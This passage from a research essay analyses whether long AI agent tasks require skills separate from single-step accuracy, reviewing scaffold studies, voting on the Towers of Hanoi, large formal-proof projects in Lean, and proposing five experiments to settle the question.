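Almost any useful scaffold helps more with long tasks. Suppose two agents both get 98% of steps right within a chain. The first also gets 98% right on isolated steps, so its σ_j is 1. The second gets 99% right on isolated steps, so its σ_j is 0.99. Both complete about 82% of 10-step tasks and 13% of 100-step tasks. If the first agent then gets a checker that halves its errors, and the second gets notes that restore its σ_j to 1, both will complete about 90% of the 10-step tasks and 37% of the 100-step tasks, although the checker only raises p. A large gain from checking therefore fits both hypotheses unless researchers also measure p.

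The gain from notes in later models is more informative. Suppose the second agent's successor has a p of 0.999. If σ_j is still 0.99, the notes will raise success on 100-step tasks from 33% to 90%, a bigger gain than before. If general improvement has also raised σ_j to 0.999, the notes will raise success only from 82% to 90%. So if long tasks need separate skills, memory aids should help more as agents get better at single steps, until developers train the missing skill.

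The results for the small model trained only on four-step workflows best fit the separate-skills prediction. The model needed no help with four-step workflows but did far better on sixteen-step ones when researchers hid the irrelevant tables. However, its narrow training may explain this difference.

### A notebook that did not help

*Beyond pass@1* reports a much broader test of memory aids, with disappointing results. Its ten open models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. The 396 tasks covered software engineering, web research and document processing, and were split equally among those that take a person up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to two hours, and more than two hours. Each model was to try each task three times in ReAct, a plain agent loop, and three times in the same loop with a notebook. The model could add a note at any point,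 and the scaffold showed the model all of its notes on every later turn.

No model did better with the notebook on tasks longer than 30 minutes. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with credit for completed subtasks. The change ran from 0.00 for MiniMax M2.5 to −0.14 for Kimi K2.5, which fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model lost 0.13, and the average loss was about 0.05. *Beyond pass@1* concludes that memory scaffolds "universally hurt", which is too strong, because the paper classifies four of the ten models as unaffected. It also labels a loss of 0.03 neutral for one model and harmful for two others.

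Two Llama models gained slightly from the notebook on tasks of up to 30 minutes but lost slightly on longer ones, which is the reverse of what the separate-skills hypothesis predicts.

This counts against the idea that models only need somewhere to write things down. It is weaker evidence about memory in general, because writing a note used up a step, and the software stopped runs that exceeded a limit on steps or on input text. The model could also still see the history of the run, so the notes mostly repeated what it already had. And it had to judge what was worth writing down, so if models lack that skill, giving them a place to write notes would not supply it.

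### Claude Code and Codex against METR's own scaffolds

Two commercial scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, prompt the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Claude Code can also start helper agents to search the code or plan the next steps. METR (2026) tested whether these scaffolds lengthen the time horizon. It compared Claude Code with ReAct, using Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with METR's own scaffold, Triframe, using GPT-5. Before every action in Triframe, one helper suggests a strategy, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals.

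Neither commercial scaffold was clearly better. When METR resampled its results to allow for chance, Claude Code had the longer horizon in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget to 32 million barely changed its horizon, so it did not seem to be short of tokens.

If Opus 4.5 could not plan and Claude Code's to-do list made up for this, Claude Code should have beaten a bare loop, but it did not. Defenders of emergent competence can argue that the model already planned well enough. One run suggests instead that a list helps a model keep track of its plan but doesn't help it judge when to abandon the plan. In that run, Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor only at the fourth step, and submitted it anyway.

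The result for GPT-5 is harder to interpret because Triframe compares possible actions at every step, which may have raised p. Noise could also hide moderate effects, although comparing scaffolds on the same tasks reduces it.

*The Horizon Gap*, which surveys the research, concludes instead that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold. Both findings could be right if most of the benefit comes from having any competent scaffold and further refinements add little.

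### A million steps without an error

*Beyond pass@1* recommends splitting long tasks into short ones instead of adding memory. It estimates that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from 79.8% to 92.9%, the model's rate on the shortest tasks. That is too optimistic if every piece must succeed for the whole task to succeed. At 92.9% per piece, the success rate for the whole task would be 86% with two pieces and 74% with four. Splitting a task into four would therefore be worse than leaving it whole, unless something detects and corrects failed pieces.

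In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to catch errors. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of 20 disks takes at least 1,048,575 moves.

Their system, MAKER, made a fresh call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, for every vote on every move. Each call received a strategy for the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the new position. MAKER threw away answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, and kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If there is only one competing wrong answer and errors are independent, the chance that the right answer wins is

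P(correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

When p is 0.999, a model has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. Setting k to 3 lowers the chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion and raises the chance of finishing the puzzle without an error to 99.9%. MAKER used k = 3 and solved the puzzle without an error.

The emergent-competence hypothesis predicts that voting on single steps can be enough, and in MAKER it was. The error rate per step also stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. But MAKER's design keeps σ_j close to 1. Each call gets a short prompt with no history, so the prompt at step 900,000 is much like the one at step 9.

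Models that had to write out the whole solution alone did far worse. Meyerson and colleagues report that leading models usually solved puzzles with five or six disks, which take at most 63 moves, but that success fell to zero with more disks. A model that got 1 move in 1,000 wrong would still solve the seven-disk puzzle (127 moves) 88% of the time. The models and prompts differed, so this comparison doesn't measure σ_j cleanly, but it suggests that the moves became harder within one long answer.

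MAKER could divide the puzzle because a good way to divide it was already known. Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy and defined in advance what counted as a step, to study execution separately from insight. The puzzle also suits voting unusually well because its whole state fits in a few lines and the strategy allows only one correct move at each step, so software can count matching answers.

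The project to replace a shop's payment software has none of these advantages. If a hundred agents voted on Monday on how to record refunds, most might choose negative payments, because that is a reasonable choice given what they knew that day. Voting removes random slips, but it makes a misjudgment that most agents share more likely to win. Even in the puzzle, some errors clustered, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. MAKER is good evidence that reliable steps are enough once someone has divided the task correctly, but it provides no evidence that a model can divide a new task.

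### The large formal proofs of 2026

Two mathematical projects came closer to testing that. Both translated a famous proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. In August 2026, Anthropic had dozens of Claude agents do this for Fermat's Last Theorem. In 11 days, they proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a 24-day project on the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The agents wrote 43.1 million lines.

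These tasks are very long by human standards. Mathematicians had expected the Fermat project alone to take years. Nobody gave the agents a complete list of steps, but they had help from the proof checker, the existing human proofs and the staff.

A proof checker that never accepts a wrong proof makes reliability much less important. Suppose each attempt at a theorem has an independent 50% chance of success. With 20 attempts per theorem, an agent has a 97% chance of proving all 29,500 theorems. Without a checker, even an agent with a 99.9% chance of getting each theorem right would have practically no chance of getting them all right.

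Lean also checks part of the plan. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform of the same name, where the Fermat agents worked. An agent there can prove a theorem by assuming several smaller statements that nobody has proved yet. Lean confirms that these statements together imply the theorem, and each becomes a separate task. A software team rarely gets confirmation that completing the parts of its plan will complete the project.

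The checker can't determine whether an unproved statement is true, so agents could have spent days trying to prove false ones. The Claude agents reviewed one another's statements to prevent this. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the project, records that one reviewer approved a false lemma on the last morning. Another agent caught the error by calculating a case that the first reviewer had only argued about.

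Claude worked from existing proofs, following a published version of Andrew Wiles's argument and adapting 106 files from two earlier projects. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the mathematician with a five-year grant for the same job said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. The agents had to fill in an enormous amount of detail, but the argument they followed was already known to prove the theorem.

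Axiom's agents also started with a plan. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows the initial blueprint they received, which had 108 milestones. The published proof turned out to have a serious gap in the Unbalanced Group Theorem. A Chinese news article, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), reports that the AI found the gap and that the repair was a collaboration with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification. The repair used a theory that Solomon had published in 1976. So the agents had expert help in finding a new argument when the published one failed.

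For the Fermat proof, people at Anthropic wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and no other mathematics. They sometimes set priorities, such as asking the agents to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon. At Axiom, engineers and mathematicians directed the agents, and the project's site names 31 contributors, eight of them for mathematics. The Fermat proof is therefore better evidence than Axiom's project of what agents can plan for themselves.

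The Claude agents planned a good deal, choosing intermediate statements, dropping routes that did not work and replacing hard statements with easier ones. They were bad at predicting how long things would take. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening. Such mistakes did little harm because a shared graph always showed which statements were still open.

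The most useful evidence for the separate-skills hypothesis comes from the failed attempts. Before Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They could do individual parts but not coordinate the whole project, and a scaffold that tracked the project solved the problem. However, Prove2Me also made Lean run faster and earlier results easier to find, and Anthropic does not report a controlled comparison. Dozens of human mathematicians would also lose track of 30,000 theorems without a shared record, so needing one does not show that models lack a skill people have.

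A large proof is also less sequential than its size suggests. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes FormaTheoria, a Chinese project that had formalised four theorems from the classification by August 2026. Its network contains 30,298 statements, but the longest chain of statements that depend on one another has 458 levels, so agents can do much of the work in parallel. The longest single run lasted 9.17 days, during which the system compressed its context hundreds of times. It tracked its progress with a map of proved results and failed routes, and passed doubtful cases to people.

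The formal proofs show that agents can complete some projects that would take people years. They are much weaker evidence about projects in which nobody knows what steps to take and no program can check the parts.

### Models trained inside their scaffolds

All these results come from a model and a scaffold working together. *The Horizon Gap* lists separating their contributions to long-task ability as an open measurement problem. The problem is harder now that developers train models inside particular scaffolds, because a model's performance in a new scaffold then depends on its familiarity with that scaffold as well as its skill.

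Suppose a model completes 60% of 100-step tasks in its usual scaffold, which includes a planner, and 40% in a bare loop. The model may be unable to plan without help, or it may be unused to the bare loop's tools. Unfamiliar tools could produce the same drop by adding a 0.4% chance of failure at each step, which would turn only about 2% of the model's successes on five-step tasks into failures. Unfamiliarity can therefore look like a missing long-task skill, because it barely affects success on short tasks but lowers it substantially on long ones.

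METR saw a small sign of such habits in GPT-5, which often ended its runs in Codex by offering to do more, though there was no user. METR also thought it plausible that GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model made for that scaffold, would use it better, but doubted that the horizon would more than double. Familiarity was probably not decisive in METR's comparison, since neither model did clearly better in its own developer's scaffold. It may matter more in newer models. In the tests with 3D scenes, GPT-6 Astra's score fell least in Codex, which could be due to familiarity or to the help that Codex gives.

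Training also makes it harder to compare generations of models. A model trained with to-do lists may learn to plan without them. Lists would then help less, as the emergent-competence hypothesis predicts, even though the model learned to plan by practising on long tasks. Another model might come to depend on its list and do badly without it, as the separate-skills hypothesis predicts, even though it could have learned to plan from short tasks if the scaffold had not always done the planning. To interpret either result, researchers would need to know which scaffolds the developer used in training and how long the training tasks were.

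## Experiments that would settle the question

Outsiders rarely know how long a model's training tasks were or which scaffolds it was trained with, so many results fit both hypotheses. Researchers could better distinguish the two by controlling the training themselves or by measuring σ_j directly. Five experiments would do one or the other. In each, the two sides should agree beforehand how to test single steps and which results would change their minds. They should also define length by the work a task requires, since, as Wang and colleagues point out, an agent that fails repeatedly can take eighty operations on a task that requires twenty.

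### Cap the training tasks at one hour

One experiment would use reinforcement learning to train two copies of a model that has not yet practised on long agent tasks. One copy would practise only on tasks that take an expert up to 1 hour. The other would do the same kinds of work, but some of its tasks would take an expert up to 16 hours. Both copies would then attempt the same new tasks of 1, 4 and 16 hours.

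Suppose both complete 95% of the one-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, they should complete 0.95^4, or 81%, of the four-hour tasks and 0.95^16, or 44%, of the sixteen-hour ones. If the short copy lacks a skill and this halves its success at sixteen hours, it will complete only 22%. The number of tasks per arm (that is, per copy) needed to tell two success rates p₁ and p₂ apart is

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

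where m is the average of p₁ and p₂. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. For 44% and 22%, n is about 70. Shorter tests are much less efficient. If the shortfall builds up evenly after the first hour, the short copy will complete 71% of the four-hour tasks instead of 81%, and detecting that takes about 250 tasks per arm.

Seventy tasks is a minimum, because tasks from the same family tend to succeed or fail together. With three tasks per family and a correlation of 0.5 between their outcomes, the experiment needs 140 tasks. Running each task several times would not make up for having too few tasks, because repeated runs of one task usually end the same way.

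The one-hour score needs far more data. A copy that completes 94% of one-hour tasks should complete 37% of the sixteen-hour ones, and a copy that completes 96% should complete 52%. A two-point difference on one-hour tasks could therefore produce a 15-point gap on sixteen-hour tasks, even with no skill missing. To measure a 95% success rate to within one point, researchers need about 1,800 independent one-hour tasks.

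The formula can also be wrong when tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent never fails on half of the tasks and has a 10% chance of failing in each hour on the other half, it completes 95% of one-hour tasks and 59% of sixteen-hour ones, but the formula predicts 44% for the latter. The long copy's actual score is therefore a better standard for the short copy than the formula's prediction, provided the two copies score the same on one-hour tasks.

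It is hard to match the amount of practice across task lengths. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* trained its small models on 800 actions at every length, so they practised on 200 workflows of four steps but only 50 of sixteen. The paper notes that equal numbers of actions do not equalise the text a model reads or the computing power it uses. Researchers could run the comparison twice, once with equal numbers of actions and once with equal computing power.

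The scaffold can also create transfer by itself. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) examines scaffolds in which a model splits a long task and passes the pieces to separate calls. After reinforcement learning on an easier task that splits in a similar way, the model could handle longer tasks, because each call still resembled what the model had practised. The experiment should therefore run both copies in the same plain loop and test a splitting scaffold as a separate condition.

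To test the flexible versions of the hypotheses, researchers would repeat the experiment with a larger model and with more short-task training. Defenders of emergent competence should concede if the short copy stays far behind at sixteen hours, despite equal one-hour scores, and neither change narrows the gap. Defenders of separate skills should concede if the short copy keeps up, or catches up without any long practice. Keeping up needs a numerical threshold, such as a loss of no more than 10 points. Ruling out a larger loss with the same confidence takes nearly 400 tasks per arm, so showing that no skill is missing takes many more tasks than finding a large missing skill.

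Nobody has published this experiment on a frontier model, but several 2026 studies ran parts of it. *CrossEnv* (2026) trained models on workflows of up to 14 tool calls and tested them on workflows of 16 to 18 and 24 to 28 calls. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters improved on both sets as training went on, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model got worse on longer tasks late in training. This is mild evidence that transfer depends on general ability. But the longest test workflows were only twice as long as the longest training workflows, and the score was the average share of checks passed, which can rise without the model completing any more tasks.

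*The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2026) controlled everything its models learned, from pretraining onwards. The models worked in artificial worlds, such as a fantasy alchemy shop, where they combined items by recipe to make others. Practice on the individual skills was not enough for long plans, but adding a small number of long examples helped substantially. This favours the separate-skills hypothesis and suggests that such skills may take few long examples to teach. However, a model trained only in such worlds has little general ability that could substitute for practice on long tasks.

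Kim and colleagues found transfer with small models, but Motwani and colleagues found almost none. The cap would also test the assumption in Motwani and colleagues' proof that practice below a given length cannot change σ_j at that length.

### Compare whole projects with chains of the same steps

METR's long tasks may be hard because they are long or because they contain harder steps. To separate these explanations, researchers can vary length and step difficulty independently. They would build tasks of 4, 16 and 64 steps from steps that an agent gets right 99% or 95% of the time when it attempts each one by itself, then present each task in two ways.

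In the project version, the agent receives one overall goal and must work out how the parts affect one another. In the chain version, it does the same steps in the same order and one session, but each step comes with a clear question and the earlier facts it depends on. With the shop's payment software, the project agent chooses how to record refunds and later finds that the tax report is wrong. The chain agent faces the same choice and the same bug, but the bug comes with a reminder of how the software records refunds.

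The table shows what to expect if σ_j is 1 in the chain and 0.98 after the first step in the project. If projects require no further skill, the project columns should match the chain columns.

| Steps | Easy steps, chain | Easy steps, project | Hard steps, chain | Hard steps, project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 90% | 81% | 77% |
| 16 | 85% | 63% | 44% | 33% |
| 64 | 53% | 15% | 4% | 1% |

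The long tasks with easy steps are the most useful. Agents almost always fail tasks with 64 hard steps under either hypothesis, so comparing results on those tasks can't distinguish the two.

A further condition would test whether thinking to ask a question is a separate skill. The agent works on the whole project, but at the right moment someone asks whether an earlier decision could have caused the bug. If the agent answers correctly when asked but rarely considers the possibility unprompted, it lacks the habit of using knowledge it already has.

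If agents did worse on projects than on the matching chains, that would refute the strong emergent view, which fixes σ_j at 1. The gap would count against the flexible view only if it persisted in larger models from the same family that had no more practice on long tasks than the smaller ones. If agents do as well on 64-step projects as on the matching chains, defenders of separate skills should concede that integration is not the problem.

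A November 2026 study by Huang, Hua and colleagues, *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, comes close to this design. It distinguishes a command-line task's work, the number of operations it needs, from its depth, the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one result before choosing the next command. The researchers estimated depth by telling agents how many turns they had and finding the smallest limit under which an agent succeeded. Many supposedly long tasks were shallow. Of 296 solved tasks from automatically generated collections, 278 needed at most three turns.

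In two collections curated by people, tasks were harder only when they combined a lot of work with more than one turn of depth. On average, their pass rate was at the 29th percentile of its collection, while the other three combinations of work and depth averaged between the 53rd and the 59th. This looks like the interaction that the separate-skills hypothesis predicts. But the deepest tasks often involved misleading defaults, old software or damaged files, so their individual steps may have been harder too.

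Huang and colleagues also built 105 deep tasks, most with six segments that the agent receives one at a time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached and completed all six in 47% of runs, while GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74% and completed all six in 16%. They present this as small differences compounding over a long task. But this compounding would occur under either hypothesis, because the share of runs that pass every segment always equals the product of the pass rates of successive segments.

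We still need to know how often an agent passes segment five when it starts there. This is easy to measure with these tasks, because replaying the reference solution puts the software in the correct state before any segment. Each task costs about $1.08 to generate. Huang and colleagues also took 25 tasks and merged each one's segments into a single instruction, which is close to turning a chain into a project. When they measured depth again on the merged tasks, it did not fall in 68% of them. Comparing success rates on the two versions would supply much of the evidence this design needs.

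### Replace one part at a time with a correct one

Agents on long tasks have to plan, keep a record of the current state and check for errors. Researchers could supply each function separately by giving the agent a plan that an expert has checked, an exact record of the state or a reliable warning after every mistake. They would test all eight combinations of supplying these functions or leaving them to the agent, at several task lengths.

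As with any scaffold, a gain that grows with task length is not enough to show a missing skill, so the experiment has to first measure accuracy on isolated steps, with and without the same help. Suppose an exact record raises this accuracy from 98% to 98.5%. If σ_j is 1, success on 100-step tasks should rise from 13% to 22%. If it rises to 40%, the record must be replacing something the agent does worse in long tasks than in short ones.

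Giving a model correct information can also make it worse at part of a task. Serval tested this with the 400-record task by listing, before each record, all the codes that had already appeared. With the list, Qwen3-8B's rate of first mistakes in spotting repeated codes fell by about half. But the model miscounted the records in all 20 runs, which it had never done without the list. A single score for the whole task could have failed to show either effect.

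Extra text can cause errors by itself, so the experiment also needs a control with irrelevant text of the same length. In another of Serval's tests, irrelevant text before every record made the count fail in 15 of 20 runs. Adding an exact reminder of the count prevented every failure. The reminder also worked better than neutral text of the same length, so the benefit came from the information in it.

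*PACE* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding sessions. It examines which earlier text a model should keep available when it cannot keep everything, and uses perfect memory as the upper limit. One small model, Mistral-7B, passed only 40% of the checks even with perfect memory. In most of the failures that remained under PACE's own method, the code broke even though the model had recalled every fact. A better record would not help in those cases, because the model could not do the step.

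The study also replaced a perfect plan of the dependencies between steps with a plan written by Qwen3-8B. The model found 90% of the dependencies and added no false ones, and the system passed 69 of 75 checks. So planning was not much of an obstacle in these sessions, although a plan for a month's work would be much harder to write.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* went further in one respect by supplying both the plan and the knowledge, but it tested only simple sums. A full version would use realistic tasks. The results would count against emergent competence if a correct plan or record helped far more than one would expect from its effect on single steps, and helped strong models as much as weak ones. Defenders of separate skills should concede if all three replacements together helped no more than one would expect from the isolated steps. They would have to agree in advance on the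 list of functions to replace, because otherwise they could still name a fourth that nobody had replaced.

### Look for a second ability in existing scores

If long tasks need their own skills, two AIs that do equally well on short tasks should sometimes differ on long ones. A statistical model can look for such differences in scores that already exist:

log-odds of success = a + b × L − d

Here a is an AI's ability on short tasks, d is a task's difficulty, and L is the logarithm of the task's length in hours, set to zero for tasks of an hour or less. b is how well the AI handles extra length. On the flexible emergent view, a determines b. If practice on long tasks matters separately, AIs with the same a will differ in b, and b is a second latent factor, an ability that we can only infer from the scores.

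METR's public data are enough for a first attempt. Nguyen and Fithian fitted models with one ability per AI to 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and left open whether more numbers per AI would fit better. METR found that a single slope for all AIs predicts best, but this is only weak evidence against large differences in b, because slopes fitted separately for each AI are noisy. A better approach would be to estimate b for all the AIs jointly, and keep the separate values only if they improved predictions for tasks left out of the fit.

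The analysis would also have to let difficulty vary among tasks of the same length. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) separates an AI's success on a task of average difficulty for its length from its success on a random task of that length. The two can differ greatly, and in a model that ignores the variation in difficulty, that variation could look like an effect of length.

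*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which analysed eight safety benchmarks and 134 models, shows one way to decide how many factors to keep. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The paper kept three because the third explained more variance than the third factor in each of 1,000 random datasets, while the fourth did not pass the same test. For long tasks, researchers could shuffle the length labels 1,000 times and check whether the real labels predict success better than the shuffled ones.

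The structure they need also has a precedent. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that affected scores on every benchmark, plus a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Here the narrower factor would affect only the long tasks.

The main problem is the small number of AIs. If a and b had an observed correlation of 0.9 across 26 AIs, the 95% confidence interval would be 0.79 to 0.95. With 134 AIs, it would be 0.86 to 0.93. Even these intervals assume that the AIs are independent, but many are successive versions from the same company.

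*When Tools Fail* (2026) hints at a second ability. Each tenfold increase in model size improved ordinary task completion about 3.66 times as much as it improved coping with faulty tools. The paper concludes that replanning and recovery do not arise naturally from scale. But a single ability can raise two scores at different rates if one of the tasks is harder. Better evidence of a second ability would be two models with the same ordinary completion rate but very different fault tolerance.

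If a second factor predicted long-task success in new AIs, within each subject as well as across subjects, defenders of emergent competence should concede that one ability is not enough. The factor must predict success within each subject because long tasks may include more machine-learning research than short ones, so it could otherwise reflect skill in that subject. Finding no second factor would give defenders of separate skills less reason to concede, because companies that train heavily on short tasks probably train heavily on long ones too, so separate skills could improve together.

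### Restart agents from the middle of a task

Zhao recommends observing the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs and planted errors. To make this practical, researchers could save the files and conversation at several points in a long task, then start many runs from each point and measure how often the next hour's work succeeds.

Two agents would start from the same correct state partway through a long task. The continuing agent would have the full history of the work so far, and the fresh agent would have a short note with everything it needs for the next hour. If the continuing agent fails more often, and the gap grows at later starting points, σ_j is falling. If both agents fail equally often, but more often at later starting points, the later hours contain harder steps.

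Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10% an hour takes about 430 runs of each kind, and each run needs to last only an hour. To study the twelfth hour using complete runs with a 5% hourly failure rate, researchers would need about 760 twelve-hour runs to have 430 still correct after eleven hours. Starting from midpoints reduces the work for that measurement by a factor of about twenty.

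Correct midpoints already contain good early decisions, however, so starting from them would hide failures caused by early choices that seem reasonable but create problems later. To find these failures, researchers could start fresh agents from both agent-produced and expert-produced midpoints, using only those that pass every test so far. If the fresh agents fail more often from the agent-produced midpoints, the earlier agents left problems that the tests did not catch.

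Planting errors in an agent's work would measure how well it recovers from them. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* uses a small version of this design. Each of 200 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model began with four correct actions and the same planted invalid call, and the model then continued with 27 of its 32 calls left. Every run faced the same error at the same point, unlike errors that agents make themselves. But the software rejected the call without changing anything, so the model had nothing to repair. Experiments on long projects should plant errors that do damage, such as a wrong figure that later work uses.

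Researchers have to fix the number of runs per task in advance. In Zhao's examples, a constant hazard looked like a falling one when the number of runs depended on the task's difficulty, or when tasks that every model or no model solved were dropped. Researchers should also start runs at different times to avoid shared technical faults. Intermediate scores would add detail, since repeated checkpoints show whether an agent's progress continues, stalls or is lost (*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, 2026).

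The strong emergent view would be wrong if continuing agents did worse than fresh ones, or if they repaired damage less often than when they met the same damage as a new task. The flexible view would be hard to defend if the difference stayed the same across increasingly capable models with similar amounts of long practice. Defenders of separate skills should concede if the history made no difference at any midpoint, the agents' midpoints were as good as the experts', and the agents repaired planted errors as reliably as fresh agents did.

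### Which to run first

The flexible versions differ on whether long practice changes σ_j when general ability stays the same. Only the one-hour cap changes the amount of long practice directly. The other designs measure σ_j, or something close to it, in existing models, so they rely on whatever training differences those models happen to have. The table ranks the designs from cheapest to most expensive.

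| Design | What it needs | Who could do it | How well it separates the flexible versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second ability in existing scores | Reanalysis of public data | Anyone | Poorly, because few AIs have long-task scores and their training is unknown |
| Projects and chains | New tasks and several thousand runs | A university group | Moderately well with open models of several sizes |
| Correct parts | The same, plus checked plans and records | A university group | Less well, because weak models should benefit under both views |
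| Saved midpoints | Long tasks, saved states and hundreds of runs per condition | A well-funded group, with open models | Fairly well if the models' training is known |
| One-hour cap | Several large training runs and at least 70 sixteen-hour tasks | A frontier laboratory | Best |

The midpoint experiment is hard to run on closed models because outsiders often cannot see or restore a model's earlier reasoning. The model's developer can do both, and also knows how long the training tasks were. Developers could publish the distribution of training-task lengths for models that METR has already tested, which would improve the design that needs the fewest resources without requiring them to run anything.

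Smaller groups could try the cap without waiting for a laboratory. Men and colleagues have released their code, models and data, so others could train short and long copies in the same artificial worlds at several model sizes. If the gap between the copies shrank steadily with size, a laboratory would have reason to expect the same in frontier models, though recipes in an alchemy shop are very different from a week of software engineering.

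A laboratory that trains both copies should also run the midpoint test on them. Success rates at sixteen hours would show whether the short copy falls behind, and the midpoint test would show whether it makes worse early decisions, loses track of the work or fails to repair its mistakes.
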